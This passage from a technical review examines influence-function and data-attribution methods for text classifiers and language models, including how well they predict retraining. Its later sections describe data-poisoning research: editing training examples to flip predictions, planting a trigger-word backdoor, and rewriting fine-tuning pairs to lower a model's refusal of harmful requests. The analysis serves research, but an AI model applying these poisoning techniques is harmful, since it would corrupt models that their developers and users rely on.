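with $v$ held constant. The dot product in brackets is a single number, so the software that computes gradients can simply differentiate it again. For one training example this takes about as long as an ordinary gradient.

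The method of conjugate gradients turns the equation into a minimisation problem:

$$u = \arg\min_v \; \tfrac{1}{2}v^\top H v - v^\top\nabla_\theta f$$

The expression has gradient $Hv - \nabla_\theta f$, which is zero exactly when $v = u$. Each step uses one Hessian-vector product to choose a direction that does not undo the progress of earlier steps. An exact answer can take $p$ steps, though far fewer usually give a good approximation. But every step goes through the entire training set. On IMDB, a hundred steps for one test review would take about as much computation as 33 training runs.

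Koh and Liang found a random method much faster. It starts from $v_0 = \nabla_\theta f$ and repeats

$$v_j = \nabla_\theta f + (I - H)\,v_{j-1}$$

If the sequence converges, its limit $v$ satisfies $v = \nabla_\theta f + v - Hv$, so $Hv = \nabla_\theta f$ and $v = u$. In the two-word model, the sequence goes from $(1, 0)$ to $(1.33, -0.33)$ and $(1.56, -0.56)$, and reaches $(1.98, -0.98)$ after ten steps. The method is fast because each step replaces $H$ with the Hessian of one randomly chosen training example. Koh and Liang averaged the results of ten runs of 5,000 steps each. For a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, the estimated influences were accurate, although the ten runs together took fewer steps than there were images. A single run was enough to identify the most influential images.

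The recursion is harder to use on deep networks. It requires the curvature to be at most about 1 in every direction. Scaling down the loss achieves this, but the estimate then converges slowly in flat directions. After 5,000 steps, less than 1% of the error remains where the curvature is 0.001, but 61% remains where it is 0.0001. Where the curvature is negative, the error grows. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that the recursion became less stable on BERT as they included more layers, so they used only the top five. Even then, one test sentence took about five minutes on a 2015 graphics card, and all 1,821 sentences in their sentiment test set would have taken six days.

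A common remedy is to use a different matrix. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters and keeps only the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. This curvature is never negative. The paper then adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, a step called damping, so that $G + \lambda I$ always has an inverse. Damping limits how far the estimate moves along flat directions. With a slope of 0.01 and a curvature of 0.001, the undamped movement is 10, but with $\lambda = 0.01$ it is 0.9. The estimate therefore depends on the choice of $\lambda$, and if $\lambda$ is much larger than every curvature, the estimate becomes proportional to a plain dot product of two gradients.

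### All the input features at once

Perturbation influence looks more expensive still, because the mixed derivative $M$ pairs every parameter with every input feature. A review of 227 tokens has $227 \times 768 = 174{,}336$ features, so for BERT $M$ would have $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ entries. But the formula needs only the product of $M^\top$ and $u$, and

$$M^\top u = \nabla_x\big(\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)^\top u\big)$$

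The bracketed expression is again a single number. Differentiating it once more, this time with respect to the input, and multiplying by $-1/n$ gives the perturbation influence of every feature.

For text, one such gradient gives a rough score for every possible substitution. The score is the dot product of the gradient with the difference between the new word's embedding and the old one's. With 30,000 tokens and 227 positions, that is 6.8 million possible edits. These scores are still perturbation estimates, so they have the weakness that the two-word model illustrates.

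### Leaving out layers or curvature

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to treat everything below the output layer as fixed. For a two-label classifier built on the smaller BERT, that leaves 1,538 parameters and a Hessian of 2.4 million entries, which any computer can invert. Pezeshkpour and colleagues needed less than a hundredth of a second per test sentence. The estimates then omit any effect the training example had on the fixed layers, including the embeddings. The researchers found that estimates from the last layer and from the top five layers ranked training examples similarly, but they had no ranking from the whole network for comparison.

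TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, drops the Hessian altogether and follows the training run instead. When training takes a step of size $\eta_t$ on example $z$, the parameters move by $-\eta_t\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_t)$, so the test loss falls by approximately

$$\eta_t\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_t)^\top\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_t)$$

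The TracIn score of $z$ is the sum of the approximate reductions in test loss over all the steps that used $z$. A positive score means that the example lowered the test loss, whereas influence uses the opposite sign convention. In a small digit classifier, the approximate and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978.

Calculating the full sum means replaying the training run, so in practice Pruthi and colleagues add up the dot products at $k$ saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

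$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_i)^\top\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_i)$$

The checkpoint version doesn't use the exact parameters the model had when it trained on each example. A small compensation is that it gives two identical examples the same score, whereas the full sum gives them different scores because training reaches them at different moments, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out.

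TracIn also differs from retraining because it measures how much the test loss fell at the steps that used $z$ and ignores how later steps would have made up for $z$'s absence. Pruthi and colleagues see this as an advantage when the data contain near-duplicates, since deleting one of two copies may change nothing even though the model learned from both. This is a fair point when explaining where a prediction came from, but a prediction of the effect of editing only one copy should be close to zero.

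Many researchers go further and use only the final checkpoint, a method called Grad-Dot. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that a few unusual examples have such large gradients that the dot product overstates their influence, so some researchers use cosine similarity instead. But cosine similarity ignores the length of the gradients, so it can rank examples by influence but cannot estimate how large their influence is. The final checkpoint may also be a poor choice. In Pruthi and colleagues' digit classifier, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the full calculation than the final one did, because gradients shrink as the loss levels off.

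Pruthi and colleagues note that their formula also applies to examples outside the training data, so one can score an edited copy and subtract the original's score. Leaving out $H^{-1}$ can still give misleading scores. In the third review of the two-word model, plain dot products give "good" a word-erasure score of 1/3 and "plot" 2/3, which reverses the ranking that retraining confirmed.

### Which layers to keep

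Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, kept the opposite end of the network from the output layer. Their variant of TracIn uses only the word embeddings. These account for 23 million of BERT's parameters, but a text produces gradients only for the embeddings of words it contains. The dot product therefore reduces to a sum over the words $w$ that the two texts share:

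$$\sum_{w \,\in\, x \,\cap\, x_{\text{test}}} \nabla_{\theta_w} L(z)^\top\, \nabla_{\theta_w} L(z_{\text{test}})$$

where $\theta_w$ is the embedding of $w$. This is more than word matching, because each gradient has passed back through the whole network and depends on how the text uses the word. It also splits the score by word. One training comment, labelled non-toxic, contained both "lazy" and "end". For a toxic test comment that called someone lazy, "lazy" accounted for 7.6 of the total of 9.2. For another that suggested ending one's life, "end" accounted for 3.12 of 3.45. A training word that does not occur in the test text gets no score of its own, although the markers at the start and end of every text can still register a similarity in meaning.

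Yeh and colleagues compared the methods by deleting the 10 to 100 training comments that each method ranked as most supporting a prediction, then retraining the model. The model's output for the correct label fell by an average of 0.100 with the embedding scores and 0.013 with last-layer TracIn. They attribute the difference to later layers responding similarly to many different texts, which gives individual examples large scores that mostly cancel out.

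Vitel and Chhabra (2025) dispute that explanation in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*. They added noise to training data, removed the 30% of examples that scored worst and retrained. The amount of cancellation in a layer did not reliably predict how well its scores worked, and scores from the middle layers worked better than those from the first or last. Both results may hold, because cleaning up a dataset is a different task from explaining one prediction, but neither experiment involved editing words.

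### Two ways to avoid training gradients

Similarity retrieval uses no gradients. It ranks training examples by how close their final internal representations are to that of the test input. This took Pezeshkpour and colleagues less than a ten-thousandth of a second per test sentence. Deleting the most similar examples changed predictions about as much as deleting those that influence functions ranked highest. But the measure does not use the training labels, so it cannot distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues stress that similarity is not guaranteed to reflect influence. It also does not estimate the effect of an edit.

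Another shortcut exploits the symmetry of the influence formula. If one moves the parameters a small distance $c$ along $u$ in each direction, with $f$ the test loss, then

$$L(z,\hat\theta + cu) - L(z,\hat\theta - cu) \approx 2c\,u^\top\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The right-hand side is the influence of $z$ times $-2c$, and the left-hand side requires only two loss values. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, do this for language models with ten steps in each direction. They keep only the diagonal of their curvature matrix, so the method ignores interactions between parameters. They also rank examples by the absolute difference, which discards the sign that anyone choosing between edits would need.

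### EK-FAC

EK-FAC keeps an approximation of the curvature that is small enough to store. Consider a layer that multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix $W$. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output, the gradient with respect to $W$ is $g a^\top$. The simpler method behind EK-FAC, called K-FAC, makes two assumptions: that different layers do not interact, and that within a layer $a$ and $g$ are statistically independent. The layer's part of $G$ then factors into two small matrices,

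$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

where $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The averages run over training inputs, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. For one of BERT's 768-by-768 weight matrices, the full block would have 350 billion entries, but $A$ and $S$ together have 1.2 million. To multiply a gradient by the inverse, one arranges it as a matrix $V$ of the same shape as $W$ and computes $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$.

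EK-FAC relaxes the independence assumption. It keeps the principal directions (eigenvectors) that $A$ and $S$ define, but measures the curvature $\Lambda_i$ along each one from the data instead of taking it from the product. To apply the damped inverse, one expresses the gradient in these directions, divides each component by $\Lambda_i + \lambda$, and converts the result back. EK-FAC still leaves out all interaction between layers.

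Finding the directions takes the most computation, but it happens only once per model, and every later test input reuses the result. Grosse and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of the random recursion with a small fraction of the computation. They applied EK-FAC to language models of up to 52 billion parameters, though only to some of the layers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran it on models of up to 110 billion parameters with *dattri-LLM*, a software library for such methods. Scoring 512 training passages against 64 test passages on one current graphics card took 17 seconds for GPT-2, a language model about the size of BERT, and 57 minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters. Randomly compressing the gradients cut the 57 minutes to about two, but the correlation with retraining fell from 0.40 to 0.30.

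### Splitting a score over the words

The same factors allow a score to be split by position in the text. A network like BERT applies each weight matrix at every position $t$, so the gradient for that matrix is a sum, $\sum_t g_t a_t^\top$. Let $R$ be the layer's part of the test gradient, arranged as a matrix. For Grad-Dot one uses it as it is, and for EK-FAC one first multiplies it by the damped inverse. Liu and colleagues give the contribution of position $t$ as

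$$\tau_t = g_t^\top R\, a_t$$

Adding these up over positions and layers gives $u^\top\nabla_\theta L(z)$, the example's score. This also works for a review classifier, because the gradient has a separate term for each word even though the loss, which uses a single label, does not. The output layer is an exception, since in BERT it reads only the vector at the start marker, so a last-layer score cannot be divided among the words.

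In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a language model has to complete a sentence about a stingray that feeds on "caridean shrimp", a phrase that appears in the training paragraph. Grad-Dot gave its highest score to a fragment of the word "hunts", whereas EK-FAC's scores were concentrated on "of caridean".

It is tempting to read $\tau_t$ as the effect of the word at position $t$, but changing a word affects more than its own term. The network mixes information between positions, so a new word alters the inputs $a_t$ elsewhere. It also alters the prediction, and with it the gradients $g_t$ everywhere. With tildes for values after the edit, the score changes by

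$$\sum_t \big(\tilde g_t^\top R\,\tilde a_t - g_t^\top R\,a_t\big)$$

and the sum runs over every position, not only the edited one.

This happens even in the two-word model, where "plot" has a negative share in the third review's influence even though deleting it lowers the test score. Deleting "plot" changes the model's error on the review from −1/3 to +1/3, which reverses the sign of the contribution from "good".

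Token shares can still help find relevant training texts. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a language model invented facts, so they knew which documents each answer came from. In one test with Grad-Dot, ranking documents by their average score over all tokens recovered 1% of the correct documents, because the average included many irrelevant tokens and only a few informative ones. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30%.

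They also changed the loss used to compute gradients. With the usual loss, the gradient for a token that the model predicts with probability $p$ contains the factor $1-p$, so it is close to zero for facts the model has learned well. Using the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, removes that factor. This change alone recovered 35% of the documents, and both changes together recovered all of them. Across six methods, the combination raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points on average.

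On an existing benchmark of real facts, Yu and colleagues deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained. The new loss again helped, increasing the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for one method. Selecting the top tokens made little difference on this benchmark. These results concern finding documents, and keyword matching, which uses no gradients, also did well on the invented facts. For estimating the effect of an edit, the factor $1-p$ should probably stay, since it is part of the gradient that training follows.

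### Searching for the best edit

Scoring one edit takes little compute, but a search has to score many. Meng and colleagues look for the single word substitution in a training review that most changes a saliency score, allowing only synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. A review of $N$ words with $m$ synonyms each has $N \times m$ possible edited copies, and replacement influence requires a gradient for each copy. A 227-word review with, say, ten synonyms per word would require 2,270 gradients.

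Meng and colleagues therefore compute the word-erasure score of every word, pick the word with the highest score, and compare only that word's synonyms by replacement influence. This takes $N + m$ gradients, or 237 in the example. It can miss the best edit because erasing a word is different from replacing it with a synonym. A word with a high word-erasure score may have only synonyms that the model processes almost identically, while a lower-scoring word may have one that the model processes quite differently. To reduce this risk, they also try the synonyms of five randomly chosen words and keep the best edit overall, which brings the total to about 287 gradients.

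Ranking the words by their token shares would take even less computation, because one gradient covers all 227, but a share can have the wrong sign. Changing several words at once takes much more computation, because the same review has about 2.6 million possible pairs of substitutions. The two-stage search covers only single words.

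## How accurate are the estimates for neural networks?

The usual test of an influence estimate is to delete one training example, retrain the model, and compare the actual change in a test loss with the estimated one. Researchers repeat this for a few dozen or a few hundred examples and report a correlation. Pearson's correlation is 1 if a plot of actual against estimated changes is a rising straight line, and Spearman's is 1 if the two sets of changes rank the examples in the same order. Neither correlation shows whether the estimates are the right size, because doubling every estimate would leave both unchanged.

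### Deleting one example at a time

Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched retraining for their logistic regression on handwritten digits, using the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test image. This was expected, because that model meets the conditions of the derivation. They then tested a small convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, which does not meet those conditions. It had 2,616 parameters, its training had not converged after 500,000 steps, and its Hessian needed damping. For the 100 most influential images, the Pearson correlation between the estimates and retraining was still 0.86.

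This test was easier to pass because Koh and Liang retrained from the already trained parameters instead of from scratch, and picked the examples whose effects should be largest. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) ran a similar test and also found good agreement for the top-ranked images, but much worse agreement for images at the 30th percentile of influence. Even for the top-ranked images, Spearman's correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

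They then moved to deeper networks. For each one they took the 40 most influential training images for a test image with the highest loss, and did the same for a test image with median loss. The Spearman correlations with retraining were as follows, with the networks ordered roughly from shallow to deep:

| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, median loss | Photographs, highest loss | Photographs, median loss |
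|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each figure comes from one test image, so small differences between rows mean little, but the overall decline is clear. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, both correlations were below 0.15 for each of two test images.

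Approximating $H^{-1}$ causes only part of the error. Basu and colleagues also trained a tiny network on measurements of flowers and inverted its Hessian exactly. The Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. For VGG13 on the photographs, however, the estimates for the highest-loss image were slightly better without weight decay. None of these experiments used text.

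### What the estimates track instead of retraining

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argued that the estimates are fairly accurate answers to a different question. They split the discrepancy between estimate and retraining into five parts:

- Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from training that continues from the current parameters.
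- Damping holds the estimated parameters close to the current ones.
- If training stopped early, retraining also makes progress that has nothing to do with the deleted example.
- The estimate replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- The solver computes the product with the inverse matrix only approximately.

The first three parts accounted for most of the discrepancy in networks ranging from small image classifiers to a two-layer language model. For the language model, the largest part came from stopping training early. In the two-word model, by contrast, all of the error came from the straight-line approximation.

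Bae and colleagues then defined a quantity that leaves out the first three parts, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\theta_s$ be the parameters at which training stopped. For the deletion of $z$, with $\epsilon = 1/n$, the PBRF gives the parameters

$$\arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i(\theta,\theta_s) \;-\; \epsilon L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2$$

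The last term is the damping, which penalises distance from the old parameters. The first penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex function rises above its tangent line. For a classifier with the usual loss it works out to

$$D_i = \sum_k p_{\theta_s}(k \mid x_i)\,\log\frac{p_{\theta_s}(k \mid x_i)}{p_\theta(k \mid x_i)}$$

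This expression does not include the correct label. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to the positive label for a positive review. Raising this to 0.99 would reduce the ordinary loss from 0.11 to 0.01 but would increase $D_i$ from 0 to 0.14. The targets are now the old predictions, so $\theta_s$ is the minimum at $\epsilon = 0$ no matter how early training stopped.

For a word swap, one replaces $-\epsilon L(z,\theta)$ with $\epsilon L(\tilde z,\theta) - \epsilon L(z,\theta)$. To first order, the parameters then change by

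$$-\frac{1}{n}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\big(\nabla_\theta L(\tilde z,\theta_s)-\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_s)\big)$$

This is replacement influence with the damped Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian, which is the form that EK-FAC approximates.

To test the idea, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the estimated changes in test loss with those from three alternatives. Across five image networks, the Pearson correlation ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 for retraining from scratch, from −0.28 to 0.51 for retraining from the trained parameters, and from 0.81 to 0.99 for the PBRF. Spearman's correlation with the PBRF was lower for some networks (0.52 for LeNet). With only 20 deletions, a correlation of 0.4 in either direction could easily be chance, but the gap between the PBRF and the two kinds of retraining is too large to be chance.

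The estimate describes the effect of adjusting a trained model to account for the edit while holding its other predictions in place. If a developer instead retrains from scratch on the edited reviews, those predictions are free to change, and the labels of all the other reviews affect the parameters again. The actual change can therefore be much larger or smaller than the estimate, or have the opposite sign.

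Bae and colleagues reply that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples and poisoning data, do not need exact retraining. This is convincing for mislabelled examples, because a person can check the labels of whatever the search finds. It is less convincing for poisoning, because the victim normally does train on the poisoned data.

The PBRF has since become a benchmark itself. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) judges estimates for groups of examples against it rather than against retraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents it as a way around the original formula's poor performance in practice. But much of the improvement comes from changing the target from retraining to the PBRF, and a method that matches the PBRF closely can still predict retraining badly.

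### How long a prediction holds

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, traced the main problem to the training process. They proved that the influence formula can still work when the loss is non-convex. If the Hessian has an inverse at a point where the gradient is zero, then a slightly changed loss has such a point nearby, and the formula gives the direction to it. But training is not guaranteed to reach that nearby point.

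They therefore followed the training steps. Suppose example $z$ gets extra weight $\epsilon$ at every step, and let $d_t$ be the rate at which the parameters after $t$ steps change with $\epsilon$. For plain gradient descent with step size $\eta_t$, their result amounts to

$$d_{t+1} = d_t - \eta_t\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_t) - \eta_t H_t d_t$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss at that step. The middle term is the new contribution of $z$. The last one, which TracIn leaves out, carries earlier differences forward. Where the curvature is positive, the last term shrinks old differences. Where it is negative, they grow. With a curvature of −5, about the most negative value in the researchers' image network, and a step size of 0.01, a difference grows by 5% per step and doubles in about 14 steps.

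Schioppa and colleagues proved that the distance between the two training runs grows at most exponentially with the sum of the step sizes. In their experiments with BERT and an image network, the distance did grow exponentially, although actual growth is often far below a bound of this kind. Eventually the distance is no longer proportional to $\epsilon$, and a first-order estimate fails.

They tested this on text by fine-tuning BERT on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Starting from a saved checkpoint, they continued training while subtracting a hundredth of one training sentence's loss at every step. They kept the batches and other random choices the same, and compared the loss on 16 test sentences with that of an unmodified run. They did this for 32 training sentences and repeated the experiment 25 times. The estimates correlated strongly with the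 actual changes after a few steps, but the correlation then fell quickly and stayed around zero. T5, another language model, showed the same pattern. Fine-tuning BERT on 25,000 reviews takes about 2,300 steps, so a prediction that holds for only a few steps is of little use to someone who retrains.

Training BERT with plain gradient descent slowed the decline compared with Adam, the more common method, which adapts the step size for each parameter. The conjugate gradient solver gave correlations around zero throughout because it assumes positive curvature, and a closely related solver without that assumption did better. Some reported failures of influence functions may therefore be due to the solver.

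Schioppa and colleagues concluded that the estimates suit short updates. When BERT misclassified a test sentence, they relabelled the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong label and trained for at most 50 more steps. This corrected more errors than relabelling random examples. In a small test with toxic comments, they paired 14 misclassified comments with mislabelled training comments that had high influence on them. Correcting the training comment's label fixed the error in 3.0 steps on average, compared with 5.1 when they shuffled the pairs.

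### Random seeds and data order

Measuring the effect of a single training example is hard even by retraining. The effect shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ as the dataset grows, but the variation between training runs need not shrink. On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes over the full dataset, and the loss on one test photograph fell by 0.679. The effect of removing one of the 1.2 million training photographs would probably be too small to detect among changes of that size.

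A rough calculation shows how many runs it takes to average the noise away. If results vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between the averages of $m$ runs with the edit and $m$ runs without it has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$. To detect an effect $\Delta$ at twice the standard error, one needs

$$m = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With a standard deviation of 0.02 and a word swap that changes a probability by 0.001, that is 3,200 runs of each kind.

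Using the same random seed for both runs removes much of this noise. Word swaps suit this method better than deletions, because a deletion can shift the position of every later example. But small differences between the runs can still grow during training, and the result holds for that one seed. An attacker who does not know the victim's seed needs the average effect over many seeds.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) shows how much seeds can matter in a different setting. Nautiyal used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some of its own sampled answers, to teach a language model to answer a trigger with a nonsense word. Three runs that differed only in their seed produced the word on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. For one of these models, one attribution score identified the responsible answers better than chance, but not after the model generated a fresh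 set of answers. Reinforcement learning trains on sampled text, so a classifier with fixed training data should vary less.

The effects of larger interventions are easier to measure. In an earlier, closely matched set of runs, Nautiyal deleted all the rewarded answers that showed the behaviour, and the rate of the behaviour fell by 15 to 35 percentage points on every seed. Deleting the same number of random answers changed nothing. Basu and colleagues also recommend testing groups of examples on large datasets. But Bae and colleagues found that the straight-line approximation gets worse as the group grows.

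### Deletion tests on text

Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared influence functions with similarity retrieval on SST-2 and on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The two approaches' rankings of training examples correlated only modestly, but leaving the Hessian out of the influence functions hardly changed their ranking.

They then deleted the examples that each method ranked highest for a test input, retrained BERT, and measured the average change in the probability of the label it had originally predicted. They did this for 50 test inputs, using only the last layer to compute the influences:

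| Examples deleted | Random | Influence functions | Similarity (Euclidean distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, top 50 | −0.028 | −0.054 | −0.028 |
| SST-2, top 500 | −0.021 | −0.526 | −0.540 |
| Sentence pairs, top 50 | −0.039 | −0.042 | −0.102 |
| Sentence pairs, top 500 | −0.029 | −0.407 | −0.266 |

With 500 deletions, both methods clearly found examples that affected predictions. With 50 deletions, influence functions did no better than chance on the sentence pairs, given that the random results had a standard deviation of about 0.02. If deleting the top 50 examples together barely changes a prediction, the effect of one word in one of them is likely to be very small.

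Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked at errors with a known cause. Their model often predicted that one sentence followed from another merely because the two shared many words. The average word overlap in the top-ranked training example was up to 0.56 for similarity retrieval and up to 0.55 for scores based on the cosine of the gradients, compared with 0.43 for plain influence functions and 0.40 for random examples. Plain influence functions kept returning the same high-loss examples whatever the test input.

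However, similarity is not a reliable substitute. When Yu and colleagues taught language models invented facts, similarity of final representations did badly at finding the source documents in every setting. The gradient methods also did worse when more documents stated the same fact. EK-FAC recovered 70% of the correct documents when each fact appeared in one document, but only 45% when it appeared in 50. Film reviews constantly repeat the same words and judgements, so estimates for a review classifier may have a similar problem.

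### Rewriting examples instead of reweighting them

All these tests delete or reweight training examples. Luo and colleagues also edited them, in the study where rewriting influential responses changed how often language models declined to answer. Their four open-weight (publicly downloadable) models had 1 to 7 billion parameters and were fine-tuned on 64,000 instruction-response pairs. For each model, they used EK-FAC to estimate each pair's influence on the probability of refusing 300 unanswerable questions, then selected the 1,600 pairs with the highest influence and the 1,600 with the lowest.

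They then trained each model again from the same starting point, with the data in the same order. In different runs they deleted the selected pairs, doubled their weight, replaced their responses with stock refusals, or replaced them with stock phrases of compliance. As a control, they applied the same changes to random pairs. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined to answer after the refusal rewrites:

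| Model | No change | Random pairs rewritten | Highest-influence pairs rewritten | Lowest-influence pairs rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting selected pairs raised the rate by 7 to 21 points, compared with at most 5 for random pairs. Compliant rewrites lowered the rate. The effect grew as the number of rewritten pairs increased from 800 to 3,200. Deleting pairs or giving them extra weight produced no such pattern and sometimes moved the rate in the wrong direction, even though influence is defined as the effect of a change in weight.

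Gradient size may explain part of this contrast. Deleting a response that the model already fits well removes a small gradient, while adding a stock refusal to which the model assigns low probability adds a large one. After the lowest-influence rewrites, OLMo2-7B also refused more questions that it should have answered. Its precision, the share of refusals that were appropriate, fell from 77% to 68%.

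On OLMo2-1B, choosing which pairs to rewrite by influence worked better than choosing them by Grad-Dot, gradient length or training loss. Rankings from that small model also generally beat random selection on the other three models, which would matter to an attacker who has only a substitute model.

A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, gave more mixed results. The unmodified OLMo2-7B scored 84% on HarmBench, a set of such requests. Compliant rewrites reduced this to 42% for the highest-influence pairs, 58% for the lowest and 63% for random ones, while deleting pairs or giving them extra weight left it between 81% and 86%. On another set of requests, however, the score fell from 79% to 35% with rewrites of random pairs, compared with 33% for the highest-influence pairs and 47% for the lowest. The drop on that set came almost entirely from the content of the rewrites, and the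 choice of pairs made little difference.

The ranking by influence helped to find good places to edit. Predicting what an edit will do is a separate problem, which replacement influence is meant to solve. For the refusal rewrites, replacement influence was largest for the lowest-influence pairs, and rewriting those pairs had the largest final effect in three of the four models. That is encouraging, but Luo and colleagues used the calculation to explain the results afterwards. They did not compare the predicted size of any change with the measured size, or retrain after a single edit.

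### The missing test for word edits

None of these studies compares the estimated effect of a word edit with the result of retraining a neural text classifier on the edited text. Schioppa and colleagues reweighted sentences instead, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues deleted them. The error bound that Warnecke and colleagues proved does not apply to BERT, because BERT's loss is not convex.

Perturbation influence has some indirect support from work on images. Koh and Liang used it to alter a single training photograph in small steps, retraining the top layer of a network after each step. This flipped the prediction for 57% of the test photographs they targeted. The support is indirect because pixels can change gradually and, with every other layer frozen, the training problem was close to logistic regression. Neither condition holds when a word is swapped in the training text of a fully fine-tuned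 BERT.

Attacks and repairs that use these estimates to choose word edits therefore rely on a step that these experiments did not test. A successful attack would not show that the estimates predicted the effect correctly, since a search over thousands of candidates can find at least one harmful edit with estimates only slightly better than chance.

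## How have the estimates been used to edit training text so that a classifier errs?

The attacks on text grew out of an experiment on photographs. Koh and Liang took a network that already recognised many kinds of object, froze all of it except the top layer, and retrained that layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 training images of each. The classifier labelled 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of these 591 images, they looked for invisible changes to the training images that would make the retrained classifier get that one test image wrong. Altering a single training image was enough for 335 of them (57%). Altering two was enough for 77%, and altering ten was enough for all but one.

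Koh and Liang nudged every pixel of the training image in the direction that was harmful according to perturbation influence, retrained the top layer, and recomputed the influence at the new parameters. They did this 100 times per target. The estimate therefore only had to be roughly accurate for the next small step, and later steps could correct earlier errors.

The frozen layers helped the attack by amplifying small changes to the pixels. The altered images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when both were measured in pixels, but by about the full average distance when both were measured in the features that the top layer receives. In a separate test, changing one training image flipped the predicted labels of 16 out of 30 photographs of the same dog.

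### Why ambiguous examples are the best ones to alter

The training image in that last test showed both a dog and a fish. The model gave the correct label a probability of 77%, the lowest for any training image (the next lowest was 90%). Koh and Liang note that altering ambiguous or mislabelled images is effective because the model has a high loss on them.

The formula for a two-label top layer shows why. Let $h$ be the features the layer receives, $y = \pm 1$ the label and $q$ the probability the model gives to the wrong label. The gradient of the loss is $-q\,y\,h$, and differentiating it with respect to the features gives the mixed derivative

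$$M = -q\,y\,I + q(1-q)\,h\,\theta^\top$$

Both terms contain $q$, so a small change to an image that the model classifies with high confidence hardly changes the parameters. For the image of the dog and the fish, $q$ was 0.23, compared with 0.10 for the next most ambiguous image. This makes the first term 2.3 times as large and the factor $q(1-q)$ in the second term about twice as large.

### How much the frozen layers help

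Koh and Liang expected the attack to get harder as the training set grew. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, repeated the dog and fish task and pointed to another advantage for the attacker. The top layer has 2,048 weights, more than the number of training images, so it can fit all of them, including a poisoned one. Their attack used no influence estimates. They added one image that looked like a dog but had nearly the same features as the target fish (or the reverse), and the attack succeeded on all 1,099 test images they tried. *MetaPoison* (2020), which describes another method, reports the same success rate on ten fish.

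The attack became much harder when Shafahi and colleagues let every layer train, in an experiment with a different network and dataset. The lower layers adapted until the poisoned image's features again lay among those of its own class, and the target kept its correct label. Even with about 50 poisoned images, the attack succeeded at most 60% of the time. The figure of 57% for one altered image is therefore probably a poor guide to how a text classifier would respond if all its layers were fine-tuned.

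### Word counts instead of pixels

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) applied the influence method to a linear spam classifier that took word counts as input. The attacker copied real emails, reversed their labels, and then adjusted the word counts to raise the average test loss. The added examples equalled 3% of the training set.

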